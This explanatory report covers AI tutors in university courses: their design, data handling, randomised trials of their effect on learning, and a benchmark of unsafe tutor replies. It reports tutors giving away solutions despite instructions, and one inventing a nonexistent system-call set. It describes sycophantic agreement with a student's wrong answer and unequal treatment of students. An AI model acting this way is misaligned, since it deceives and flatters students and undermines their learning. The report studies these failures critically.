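# AI tutors in live university courses: risks to students, consent, monitoring and the choice of model

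## What an AI tutor in a live course consists of

An AI tutor is software that a course gives its students for explanation, practice or feedback. It uses a large language model to write its replies. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions in ordinary prose. Universities now use these tutors in for-credit courses, where a reply can affect what students learn, what they disclose and what grades they get.

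The language model is one part of an AI tutor. It is called the backend model because students never deal with it directly, and it usually runs on the computers of an outside company, the supplier. The course team builds an interface around it, typically a chat window, and writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent to the backend model with every student message. Some tutors also use retrieval, which looks up passages in the course materials and adds them to the request so that the reply draws on them. Many have guardrails, which are instructions or filters meant to prevent certain replies, such as a full solution to the homework. The log stores what the student wrote, what the tutor answered and any other data the system captured.

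An AI tutor in a live course differs from ChatGPT on a student's private account in who sets the terms, though both may well use the same backend model. On a private account, the student chooses the product and agrees to the supplier's conditions, and the university has no record of the conversation. Teaching style no longer separates the two very clearly. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (Simmhan and Kulkarni, 2025) points to ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, which lead a learner through a problem with hints and short questions. With an AI tutor, the university has picked the system, written at least some of its instructions and tied it to a particular course. UC San Diego's *This Bespoke AI Tutor Helps Students Learn* (2025) describes one such tutor, which researchers there built on course-specific materials as an alternative to off-the-shelf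 tools.

Tutoring software is much older than large language models. The LISP Tutor of 1983, which taught a programming language, was an early success among rule-based systems. These systems stored rules for solving problems in their subject, compared each step a student took with those rules, and flagged any step that departed from them. Some kept a running estimate of the probability that the student had learned each rule, and set more exercises until it reached 95 per cent. Later systems, such as the University of Memphis's AutoTutor, could hold a dialogue, but *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they worked only with content their designers had prepared. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) covers 52 studies of the newer systems and identifies more natural and adaptive conversation as their main advance. The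 drawback is that nobody checks a reply before the student reads it.

### One question to SENSAI

SENSAI is the AI tutor of pwn.college, a teaching platform at Arizona State University where students learn cybersecurity by breaking into practice systems. Each exercise, or challenge, hides a string of text called a flag, which students find and submit for credit. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the tutor's use in a required third-year course in spring 2025. Of the 720 enrolled students, 309 took part in the study, and they sent the tutor 142,526 queries.

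*SENSAI* (Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili, 2025) explains its design with the example of a student whose short assembly program fails to compile and who asks about the error in the chat window. The student works in a Linux container, an isolated workspace that opens in the browser but runs on the platform's own servers, so the platform can observe what happens inside it. Monitoring tools in the operating system record terminal output and track changes to the student's files. When the student sends the question, the platform adds the latest saved file and the active terminal's history (here, the faulty code and the error message) to the request. This can help a beginner a good deal. In one exchange that Nelson and colleagues read, a learner had pasted in part of an error report but left out the line that named the error. SENSAI found the line in the terminal history, while an experienced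 fellow student on the course's Discord forum, who saw only the pasted part, could not work out the problem.

The platform joins this snapshot to the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question. The system prompt is about a page of plain English. It instructs the model to be a supportive assistant that uses Socratic questioning, to avoid giving out answers and to send learners to the Discord forum in cases of doubt. It also includes the description of the current challenge. The platform resends the earlier conversation with every request because the model retains nothing between requests. It leaves out old snapshots of files and terminals, which saves money. Input text accounted for roughly 80 per cent of a bill of $1,979 for 178,074 messages over a year.

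SENSAI has no access to solutions because its designers expected students of hacking to try to trick it into revealing them. It also had no retrieval when Nelson and colleagues described it. Including lecture transcripts would have made every request more expensive and used up some of the limited text the model could read at once.

The bundle then goes from the university to the supplier, OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model (since superseded) writes the answer. Tompkins and colleagues report that they had disabled the use of this traffic for model training, and that the workspace held no student data. They acknowledge, however, that a student can type anything into the chat box. Because the conversation is sent again with each new question, a personal remark in the first message goes to OpenAI again with every later message, until the student moves on to another challenge and a new history begins.

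The model first writes "thinking", which the platform withholds, and then the response that the student sees. Both are added to the history used for later requests, so the record of a conversation can contain passages that the student has never read. The platform's log holds the queries and replies for each challenge, and the researchers linked it to completion records and survey answers for participants in the study. They then used a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to sort the queries by type, sending it each query with the captured context and the tutor's reply. Student text therefore left the university twice, once for teaching and once for research. Disabling training does not determine how long a supplier keeps its own copy, so the contract should cover retention separately.

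Students could use a toggle to remove the file and terminal from a request, and they switched this context off partway through 4.7 per cent of conversations. In 21.8 per cent of all queries, students supplied information about the state of the problem by hand, more than half the time by pasting in code or terminal output with no comment. Some of this was new to the tutor, but the pasting suggests that many students did not know what information the tutor already had, or did not trust it to use that information. Tompkins and colleagues recommend that future tutors display the context they have.

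An instruction in the system prompt makes a kind of reply less likely but cannot rule it out. When the researchers examined the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations, mostly on straightforward challenges, 14.5 per cent of those replies gave the solution away, and similar questions sometimes drew a hint and sometimes the answer. The rate across all replies is probably somewhat lower, since students tend to stop asking once they have the solution. The prompt's wording can also have unintended effects. SENSAI's prompt mentions a "hacker" user who must manipulate a program, and Nelson and colleagues found that this led the tutor to point beginners towards a security flaw in challenges that contained none.

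### Tutors that lecture

Li and Zheng classify tutors by whether they respond to questions or act unprompted, cover one subject or many, play one role or several, and stand alone or belong to a larger platform. SENSAI responds to questions, covers one subject, plays one role and belongs to a platform. In courses in India and China, the software has done considerably more of the teaching.

An AI tutor was the primary instructor of a graduate course on cloud computing at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in autumn 2025. Yogesh Simmhan, who taught the course, and Varad Kulkarni, one of its teaching assistants, built the tutor in Microsoft's Copilot for 17 students (18 by another count in the same article). They chose a subject with plenty of material already online, so that the model would need little extra.

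Every week the instructor gave the agent that week's topics, the learning goals for each and a few opening questions. The rest of its instructions, which stayed the same all term, gave it a persona and a teaching method and required it to stay on the subject and put accuracy before agreement with the student. Each week had two 90-minute lectures and one practical session. The instructor began each lecture with a short introduction, and the students then used their laptops to learn the main content from the agent at their own pace. They also had the instructor's slides, partly because the agent drew poor diagrams. Afterward they uploaded their chat transcripts, met in groups of four to write multiple-choice questions on the topic, and asked the instructor about anything still unclear.

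The human staff remained responsible for the curriculum, which they had drafted with the help of Copilot and Gemini. They also ran the introductions, the question sessions and the practical work, which the teaching assistants led. Most importantly, they kept control of the formal assessment. After each module of two to four weeks, students sat a supervised quiz without AI. The agent could set practice quizzes, but these did not count.

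Here, too, student text went to more than one place. The chats ran under the institute's Microsoft licence, which keeps them out of model training. The uploaded transcripts went to a program on Amazon's cloud, which passed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for scoring. That model rated how many of the week's subtopics a student had touched on and how deeply, on a scale from 0 to 3, and measured the length of the student's messages. Each student received a report by email, and the instructor received class totals. Simmhan and Kulkarni consider this better for privacy because no person has to read the transcripts. That is fair as far as the instructor is concerned, but the arrangement also gave the transcripts to additional companies.

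MAIC (Massive AI-empowered Course) is a platform at Tsinghua University in Beijing that simulates the whole classroom. The instructor uploads slides, and a model that reads both images and text (GPT-4V in the 2024 version) describes each one. Other software arranges the content by topic and writes a lecture script and quiz questions, which the instructor must check and correct. The platform's AI agents get additional course material through retrieval.

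In class, one human student joins an AI teacher, an AI teaching assistant and four AI classmates. The teacher delivers the script, turns the slides and takes questions, while the assistant keeps the discussion on the subject. One classmate jokes and livens things up, another raises difficult questions, a third takes notes and the fourth keeps asking about the lecture. A hidden manager agent reads the conversation and the slides covered so far, selects which agent acts next and what it does, waits a set time for the student to respond, and then selects again. Yu and colleagues compared 500 of these selections with the choices of expert teachers and teaching assistants, and judged that the agreement was still too low. In interviews, many students preferred a "continuous mode" in which the agents run through the lesson without them, which is close to watching the kind of recorded lecture that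 MAIC was supposed to improve on.

More than 500 student volunteers tried the platform over about three months in 2024, in one course on AI and another on how to study at university. Tsinghua University's *AI-Powered Learning* gives the number of volunteers as more than 700. *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 13,855 rounds of dialogue from the AI course. Each log entry includes the speaker, the time, the words and the slide on the screen.

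### The people involved

Six parties have a part in such a tutor. What each can see and change varies from course to course, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Own messages and the visible replies | What to type; in SENSAI, whether file and terminal go along |
| Instructor | System prompt, grades, and logs or summaries of them | The tutor's instructions and materials, its place in the course, the grading |
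| Teaching assistant | Students' work and questions; logs if the instructor allows it | Help in person; in MAIC, also the generated lecture material |
| Ethics board | The research plan, consent forms and stated data handling | Whether research on the students goes ahead, and on what conditions |
| University IT office | Contracts, accounts and security settings | Which products staff may use, and who has access |
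| Supplier | The requests that reach its model | The model, its filters, its price and how long it stays available |

Courses differ most in what the instructor can see. At Bangalore, the instructor saw only class totals. *Leveraging large language models to support individualized learning*, a 2025 Georgia Tech thesis on an assistant for an introductory cybersecurity course, describes tools that summarise students' exchanges with the assistant. The ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people, ordinarily works from documents and does not read conversations as they happen.

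The IT office, which students may never hear of, can limit an instructor's choice of tutor through its contracts. The Bangalore course used Copilot partly because of an existing Microsoft licence. The supplier can change the tutor more than anyone else can. Copilot ran on GPT-4o when the Bangalore course began, and students gained the option of GPT-5 partway through the term. At Tsinghua, the university and the supplier are less clearly separate, because Tsinghua University says the agents run on GLM, a model developed there.

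One person can also fill several of these roles. The instructors of the Arizona course co-authored the study of its tutor. Simmhan designed the Bangalore agent, taught the course around it, and is first author of the article on it. This overlap has practical advantages, because the people who know the material also write the prompt. But it also gives the person who grades the students an interest in how the tutor performs.

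### Grades, exit and the instructor's power

The Arizona course was required for the computer science degree, and the challenges on which students consulted SENSAI made up 80 per cent of the grade. An error by the tutor could therefore do more harm than in a laboratory trial, where a volunteer typically gives up an hour or two, loses nothing by a wrong answer and can leave. Nelson and colleagues quote a reply in which SENSAI told a learner that the platform used its own simplified set of system calls, the numbered requests a program makes to the operating system, and gave a number for one of them. No such set existed. A student with a deadline may lose an evening to such an error.

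Students at Bangalore worried about grades for a different reason. With no common lecture, they did not know how deeply to study each subtopic, and they feared that the quizzes would cover things their own conversations had missed. The instructor's occasional pop quizzes at the end of a lecture eased this concern somewhat.

A required course is also harder to leave. In the AI course on MAIC, which was voluntary, 312 students enrolled and 110 finished. Students in a required course cannot drop out at that rate without harming their degrees. They may be able to stop using the tutor and stay in the course. In the Arizona survey, 57.3 per cent of respondents said they had stopped using SENSAI or cut back, which they could do because they still had teaching assistants, office hours and the Discord forum. At Bangalore the agent delivered most of the content in class, so a student who stopped using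 it would have had to find another way to learn the material.

These conditions also limit what researchers can find out. Tompkins and colleagues considered it unethical to give the tutor to some students and deny it to others, so they could not separate the effect of how students used it from the effect of their ability. They also could not check what else students consulted. The rules forbade other AI tools, but one respondent reported switching to ChatGPT.

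Finally, the instructor has power over the students that an experimenter does not have over a volunteer. Instructors set and mark the tasks and may later write references. In Arizona and Bangalore, they were also involved in the tutor and the research on it. A student who distrusts the tutor, or does not want their conversations studied, may have to tell the person who decides their grade.

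## Whether the tutor helps or harms learning

An AI tutor harms learning if students who had it can later do less on their own than they could have if they had never had it. Detecting this harm requires a test taken without AI and a comparison with what students would otherwise have used, which may be office hours, the textbook or ChatGPT on a private account.

Satisfaction with a tutor is a poor substitute for a test of learning. Duke University's teaching centre tried a chatbot in six of its online courses. In *Does AI deliver?*, Hudson, Rogers and Kunath (2026) call the results encouraging and report that both learners and instructors recommended the tool. This is evidence about what the chatbot is like to use, but students can be badly wrong about how much AI teaches them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates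 who had studied a topic without AI how much it would have raised their test scores. The average guess was 25.5 percentage points, while the effect measured in the experiment a week later was 3.9 points.

A tutor that students ignore has failed as a product, but it would probably not affect their learning. Marks earned while students are using the tutor do not show whether it helps them learn, because the tutor may have supplied the right answers. Such marks can rise even as students become less able to do the work unaided.

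### The Maryland trial

The most worrying university result comes from Maryland. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted to test its AI tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students. Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science there, ran the trial in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*; a working-paper version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), came out in October. Rice is a co-author, so the university was reporting an unfavourable result about its own tool.

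The tutor, which Maryland calls a virtual study assistant, ran on GPT-4o and was available inside the learning management system, the website where students find readings and submit work. It retrieved information from materials that each instructor selected. Instructors could choose between a direct mode, which answered the question, and a tutor mode, which led the student towards the answer.

Liu and colleagues randomised instructors rather than students. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then assigned them at random within each group. Fifteen instructors received the tutor for all their sections and fifteen taught as usual. Randomising by instructor gives everyone in a class the same access, so students with the tutor can't pass its answers to classmates who are supposed to be without it. It also makes the instructor the unit of the experiment, which greatly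 affects how far the result can be trusted.

Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, so that they can compare tests with different scales. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, with a P value below 0.10. This means that if the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in ten. Researchers usually require fewer than one in twenty. Homework scores were no better or somewhat worse with the tutor, although homework is where AI might be expected to help most.

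Activity on the course website also fell. In sections of the same course, page views fell by 0.37 standard deviations, days active by 0.51, and recorded participation (including discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments) by 0.90. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, as for others.

Very few students used the tutor. About 73.8 per cent of their requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 per cent concerned practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own attempt. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say that they now asked their instructor fewer questions. These findings could suggest that students collected answers, did less work and learned less, but the low usage weighs against that interpretation.

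### Lower grades among students who never used it

Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session. Education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, takes these figures from the full paper and adds that most of the use came from one or two science courses, around exam dates. Bartanen argues that one would expect no effect from so little use, and that the large negative estimates are not believable on their face.

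Most of the difference in both grades and recorded participation must lie among students who never opened the tutor. The grade difference of 0.37 SD is an average over the whole class, and only 15 per cent of students opened the tutor. If they alone accounted for it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to move a middling student into the bottom one per cent. For participation, the fall would have had to be 6 SD, which is not credible. Both calculations assume that uptake in the same-course sections was close to the overall rate.

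*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), reports from the paper that grades were lower among non-users too. The blogger argues that the assistant's presence made AI seem expected or permissible and so changed how the whole class worked. This is possible, since an official chatbot on the course page could encourage students to do more of their work with ChatGPT, and instructors who know that help is available might offer less of it themselves. If an effect of this kind is real, students cannot avoid it by not using the tutor, which complicates any promise that use is optional.

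The other possibility is that the two sets of instructors differed to begin with. Random assignment tends to even out such differences when there are many instructors, but this trial had fifteen on each side. Students who share an instructor also share lectures, exams and marking habits, so their grades tend to be similar, and each extra student adds less information than an independent one would. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent students as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of students, m the number per instructor and ρ the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. Maryland had about 79 students per instructor. If a tenth of the variation lay between instructors (an illustrative figure), the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. Matching instructors by course recovers some of the lost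 information, though the comparison of identical courses uses only part of the sample.

This is especially likely to distort the participation figures, because how often a student posts or takes a quiz online depends heavily on how many posts and quizzes the instructor sets. If a few of the fifteen instructors with the tutor set very few, that could lower the average even if no student changed their habits.

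Another problem with using final grades to measure harm is that they commonly combine exams with homework, quizzes and attendance, and the person who awards them knows whether the class had the tutor. A student who skips a graded discussion loses marks but may know the subject just as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some substitution was to be expected, since students could ask the tutor about a deadline instead of looking it up. They worry more about the drop in participation, because answering a quiz is itself a way of learning. Finding out whether students learned less would require giving both groups the same supervised exam.

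The age of the model is a weaker objection. Much better models than GPT-4o are now available, and *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal gains from AI and human tutoring on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. However, the study excluded sessions that students left incomplete or rushed through, so its result applies to people who worked with their tutor. At Maryland, 85 per cent of students never opened theirs, and a better model would not have persuaded them to. GPT-4o was also the model used in the Contractor and Reyes experiment, where students with AI learned more.

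That leaves fairly good evidence that adding this tutor as an optional extra did not raise grades, and weak evidence that it reduced what students could do alone. There is little evidence here about tutors that withhold answers, because only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode. In a passage that Bartanen quotes, the researchers limit their findings to the assistant "as configured and introduced in this study".

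### Heavy use in Arizona

Cybersecurity students at Arizona State University used their tutor, SENSAI, far more. The median participant in the study sent it 353 queries in one semester. Tompkins and colleagues sorted the queries by purpose. The largest group, 34.7 per cent, were requests to check or repair the student's own work. Only 3.5 per cent were requests for a full solution, which the tutor usually resisted.

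More than half of the conversations (53.7 per cent) had three queries or fewer, and the researchers called these Short. They sorted the longer ones into two styles of about equal size, using a statistical model that infers a student's changing goals from the order of their different kinds of query. In Reactive conversations the student tends to start out confused, pastes in code or error messages, and waits for the tutor to find the fault. One participant kept sending variations of "its not working". In Proactive conversations the student arrives with a specific question, tries something, and comes back with another. A quarter of Reactive conversations contained at least one request for the solution, about twice the share among Proactive ones.

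Students completed the challenge in 94.6 per cent of Short conversations, 90.7 per cent of Proactive ones and 87.5 per cent of Reactive ones. The gap between Proactive and Reactive grew from under one percentage point in the opening module to 14.3 points in the hardest module.

The study cannot show that teaching students to ask better questions would raise their marks, because a student's ability may explain both the focused questions and the finished challenge. The difficulty of the problem can also affect the conversation, since someone stuck on a hard challenge will write more, and more desperately, than someone who needs one command. When Tompkins and colleagues compared Proactive with Reactive conversations separately in each of the nine modules, allowing for differences between students, they found no statistically reliable differences.

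The study also cannot show whether SENSAI improved learning. It had no comparison group without the tutor, and a completed challenge shows only what a student managed with help.

Nearly half of the students who stopped using the tutor or used it less said it was bad at harder challenges, and others complained of repetitive or wrong replies. Ten worried that relying on it would hold back their own learning. Eleven said they had outgrown it, which is arguably a success for a tutor. A drop in usage alone therefore doesn't show whether students were dissatisfied with the tutor or no longer needed it.

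### Trials that found gains

The best-known favourable trial took place in an introductory physics course at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students work on problems together, which is generally more effective than a lecture. Each of the 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and one in class, with half starting on each, so their results could be compared with their own. They learned more from the tutor, by an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, but it comes from two lessons and tests taken soon after them. KQED reported that the sessions at home took place at set times and were supervised over Zoom, so students had no chance to ignore the tutor. It was an open question whether even Harvard students would keep using it unprompted.

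Contractor and Reyes tested ChatGPT without course materials or tutoring instructions. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All then took a test without it, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher. Cheating may explain part of this difference. More of the students who had been allowed AI admitted to breaking the test's rules, and excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the estimate to 0.15 SD. A week later, when no one broke the rules, the advantage was 0.21 SD, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker (P = 0.068).

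Judging by the chat logs, results might vary because students use AI differently. Most users asked ChatGPT to explain things, while a few had it do the writing. Those few handed in much better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. The comparison is limited because this group was small and, as in Arizona, students chose how to use the tool.

Other university results are mixed but lean positive. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 SD from an AI tutor in a randomised trial of 334 students preparing for an exam with payments for good performance. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, set in a marketing course, reports no significant difference in interest, confidence or performance. Contractor and Reyes pooled fourteen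 earlier experiments, including some in schools, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD.

The strongest evidence from live courses comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November 2026. The researchers recruited 42 instructors of applied science and mathematics courses with 7,200 students. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own class, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to introduce its tool at once or a term later. Many of the tools were ordinary tutors that offered practice questions or hints, while others played a sceptical client or a demanding executive whom students had to convince.

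Li and colleagues measured learning much better than the Maryland study did. They counted only supervised, in-person exams on which students could not use AI, and compared each class with its own results in earlier years. Scores rose more in classes with the new tools than in classes still waiting for them, by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes. The second figure is more reliable because the class averages include everyone, while the individual data leave out students in the AI classes who declined to share their scores. If weaker students declined more often, that alone would raise the average in the individual data.

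This trial has weaknesses too. The uncertainty range for whole classes is 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. After the trial had begun, the researchers decided to exclude exams that allowed AI. Their reason is sound, but making the rule late leaves some doubt. The instructors were volunteers, most are co-authors of the article, and they knew which of their classes had the tool. Any who set and marked their own exams could have unintentionally favoured the new method.

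The trial also illustrates that student satisfaction is a poor guide to a tutor's effects. In a survey at the end of the courses, sixteen times as many students thought the AI had improved their education as thought it had made it worse. Yet official course evaluations, attendance and other measures of engagement did not improve.

### Guardrails

The belief that guardrails decide whether AI helps or harms learning goes back to *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues that reports an experiment in Turkish schools. According to Tech & Learning, nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 practised mathematics with either no AI, a tutor called GPT Base or one called GPT Tutor. GPT Base was much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give the answer. GPT Tutor used the same GPT-4 model, with instructions to help pupils find the answer themselves.

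In the practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them. GPT Base therefore harmed learning in the strict sense, even though it raised marks in practice.

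The experiment supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. GPT Tutor prevented the damage, but pupils who used it learned no more than those who practised without AI. Its instructions also included teachers' hints for each problem, so the benefit may have come as much from those hints as from withholding answers. The experiment covered only one school, one subject and four 90-minute sessions, as the blog Live in the Future points out.

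*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested training students to learn from a chatbot instead of building safeguards into the software. The study took place at the University of Tehran, in a four-week summer programme in probability and statistics for volunteers. One group practised without AI, a second used a chatbot freely, and a third used the same chatbot after training in how to learn from it. The training told students to ask for reasoning before answers, request one step at a time and check what they received. All groups took their quizzes without help.

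The training changed behaviour somewhat, with trained students following an average of 3.2 out of six good practices and untrained students 2.4. Students who used the chatbot as recommended also tended to do better on the quizzes, though not during practice. But the analysis included only 37 students, and the researchers regrouped four of those in the two chatbot groups according to how they had behaved. Students conscientious enough to follow the recommendations might have done well anyway. Amanlou and colleagues therefore call the pattern promising and make no claim about cause.

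Larger experiments give the idea some support. Contractor and Reyes found six that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool, by changing its instructions, giving written guidance or requiring notes. In four, steering learners towards doing their own thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish experiment, where students who used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used GPT Base. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores.

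Restrictions on a tutor can also backfire. In the German experiment, students who had to read on their own before they could use the tutor did worse, by 0.21 SD, than students who could use it from the start. This surprised Fischer and colleagues. Making students struggle alone may only delay the explanation they need.

Withholding answers also seems to prevent harm more than it improves learning. The Hechinger Report notes that tutors designed this way have not consistently outdone learning without AI. A University of Pennsylvania team therefore varied how exercises were chosen. Nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learned Python programming with the same AI tutor, but for some of them the software chose each next exercise to suit their progress. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam, mainly because they spent more time and effort on the exercises,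 according to AEI, an American think tank.

### Why the results conflict

The main experiments differed in more than the tutor:

| Study | How students came to use AI | Measure | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Maryland) | Optional all term; about 15% opened it | Final course grade | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
| Li and colleagues (19 universities) | Each instructor designed its place in the course | Supervised exam without AI | +0.26 SD (classes), +0.32 SD (students) |
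| Kestin and colleagues (Harvard) | Scheduled, supervised sessions | Test after each lesson | +0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Allowed in one session; about 70% used it | Test without AI a week later | +0.21 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues (Turkey) | Four practice sessions | Exam without AI | 17% lower with GPT Base, about equal with GPT Tutor |

Li and colleagues argue that their results conflict with Maryland's because instructors in their trial built their own AI tools, while earlier studies imposed one tool on everybody. This explanation is too simple, because Maryland's instructors could also choose the materials and the mode, though nearly all of them kept the default. Instructors in Li's larger trial had to submit a written plan that went beyond ordinary chatbot use and test their tools before students saw them. They also had regular meetings where colleagues presented their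 designs. One instructor never released a tool because its answers were not accurate enough. The results may differ because of how much work went into fitting the tutor to the course, but even this trial was too small to show which kinds of tool helped.

Students also used the tutors differently. In the larger trial, almost half of the students who said what they liked mentioned practice and preparation for exams, which made up about a ninth of the requests at Maryland. Working through problems is closer to what students do in an exam than reading an explanation is. A tutor that sets questions gives students a reason to work through problems, which they would have to decide to do themselves in an empty chat window.

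Scheduling or assigning work with a tutor also gets students to use it. Other factors must affect use too, since instructors in the larger trial reported that some students returned often while others tried the tool once. Even so, the effect of scheduling or assigning work makes the Harvard figures a poor forecast for a tutor that a university only makes available.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Contractor and Reyes compared students who could use AI with students who could not. In a term-long course, nobody can keep the comparison group away from ChatGPT, so the trials at Maryland and the nineteen universities measured the effect of adding an official tutor to whatever students already do in private. An optional tutor that resembles ChatGPT would be expected to have an effect near zero. The Maryland estimate is far enough below zero that explaining it requires either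 an effect on whole classes or a chance imbalance between the groups' instructors. Which of these is responsible cannot be determined from the published figures, but a repeat with more instructors and one supervised exam for all sections of a course could distinguish them. Randomly assigning whether the tutor started in direct or tutor mode would also separate the effect of the guardrail from the effect of having a tutor.

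## Unsafe replies and what students disclose

The trials measured average effects across classes, but a tutor that helps on average can still give one student a harmful reply. In a course, a reply is unsafe if a student who relies on it is likely to end up worse off, for example by believing something false, missing practice they needed or going without help in an emergency. Most unsafe replies contain nothing offensive, so filters for abusive or dangerous text usually let them through.

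### Five kinds of unsafe reply

The most familiar kind of unsafe reply is a false one. Suppose a calculus student asks whether a series must converge if its terms shrink to zero, and the tutor says yes. This is wrong, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but it sounds plausible, and a student who needed to ask probably wouldn't notice the error.

A correct reply can still do the student's work for them. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks, "Is x = 2?" The unsafe tutor answers that x is 5 and writes out every step, while the safe one asks the student to put 2 into the equation and check. However, a student who has already failed several times may need to see a worked solution.

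Agreeing with a student's mistake differs from ordinary false content because the error starts with the student, and the tutor might have answered correctly if the student had just asked the question. Researchers call this sycophancy, and a report by the EDSAFE AI Alliance, which GovTech covered, traces it to training that rewards models for satisfying users. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an anxious statistics student who has learned that a medical test detects 99 per cent of cases. She concludes that a positive result means a 99 per cent chance of disease, and writes, "Please tell me I did that right." A tutor that reassures her by agreeing has failed her. In this example 1 per cent of people have the disease and 5 per cent of healthy people test positive, so 10,000 tests produce 99 true positives and 495 false ones, and the chance of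 disease after a positive result is one in six.

Unequal treatment is harder to spot because each reply may look fine by itself. For example, two students might ask why a proof by induction works. The tutor might explain the reasoning to the one who writes fluent English, but give the one who makes grammatical mistakes a list of steps to memorise. Good teachers adjust an explanation to what a student has shown they know, but here the tutor has adjusted it to the student's English. Staff would have to compare replies to find this, for instance by sending the tutor the same question in several styles of writing.

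The last kind is a poor answer to someone in distress. For example, a student asks about the penalty for late work and adds that they no longer see a reason to be alive. The tutor replies that the penalty is 10 per cent a day and wishes them luck with the assignment. This reply may be entirely accurate, but it does nothing to help the student with their distress.

### How models score as tutors

SafeTutors is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Hazra and colleagues built it because existing benchmarks tested whether a model could solve problems or whether it produced toxic text, and a bad tutor can pass both kinds of test. They define tutor safety as the extent to which a tutor promotes authentic learning while avoiding help that undermines students' effort, self-monitoring, judgement, independence or academic honesty. They divide the risks into 11 dimensions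 and 48 narrower risks. The metacognitive dimension, for example, covers replies in which the tutor does the checking and reflecting that the student should do.

The researchers took about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry and turned them into requests designed to draw out a particular failure. Some are single messages in which the student demands a shortcut. Others are conversations of five to eight turns in which the student starts innocently and pushes harder each time. After filtering, the benchmark had 3,135 single messages and 2,820 conversations. Three language models classified every reply as harmful or not by majority vote, and two doctoral students with teaching experience rated a sample as a check.

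All eleven models failed often, and larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on only 17 of 33 combinations of subject and risk.

Hazra and colleagues emphasise that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7 per cent in single exchanges to 77.8 per cent in conversations. These figures cover only one dimension of harm, the student's relationship with the tutor, which includes excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment. Averaged over all dimensions, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. False content fell from 60.5 to 11.9 per cent.

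They also write that every model exceeded a 60 per cent harm rate on at least five dimensions in single exchanges, but their own results show that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so on only two dimensions in physics, three in chemistry and one in mathematics. In the conversations, it exceeded 60 per cent on nine or ten dimensions in every subject. A short test before launch could therefore make a tutor look much safer than it is.

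These rates do not predict how often a tutor will fail in a course, because the researchers wrote every item to provoke a failure. The conversations were more manipulative as well as longer, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. The judges applied a theory of good teaching and did not measure what anyone learned. In the German experiment, students did worse when they had to read alone before using the tutor, which is a reason to be cautious about treating all direct help as harmful.

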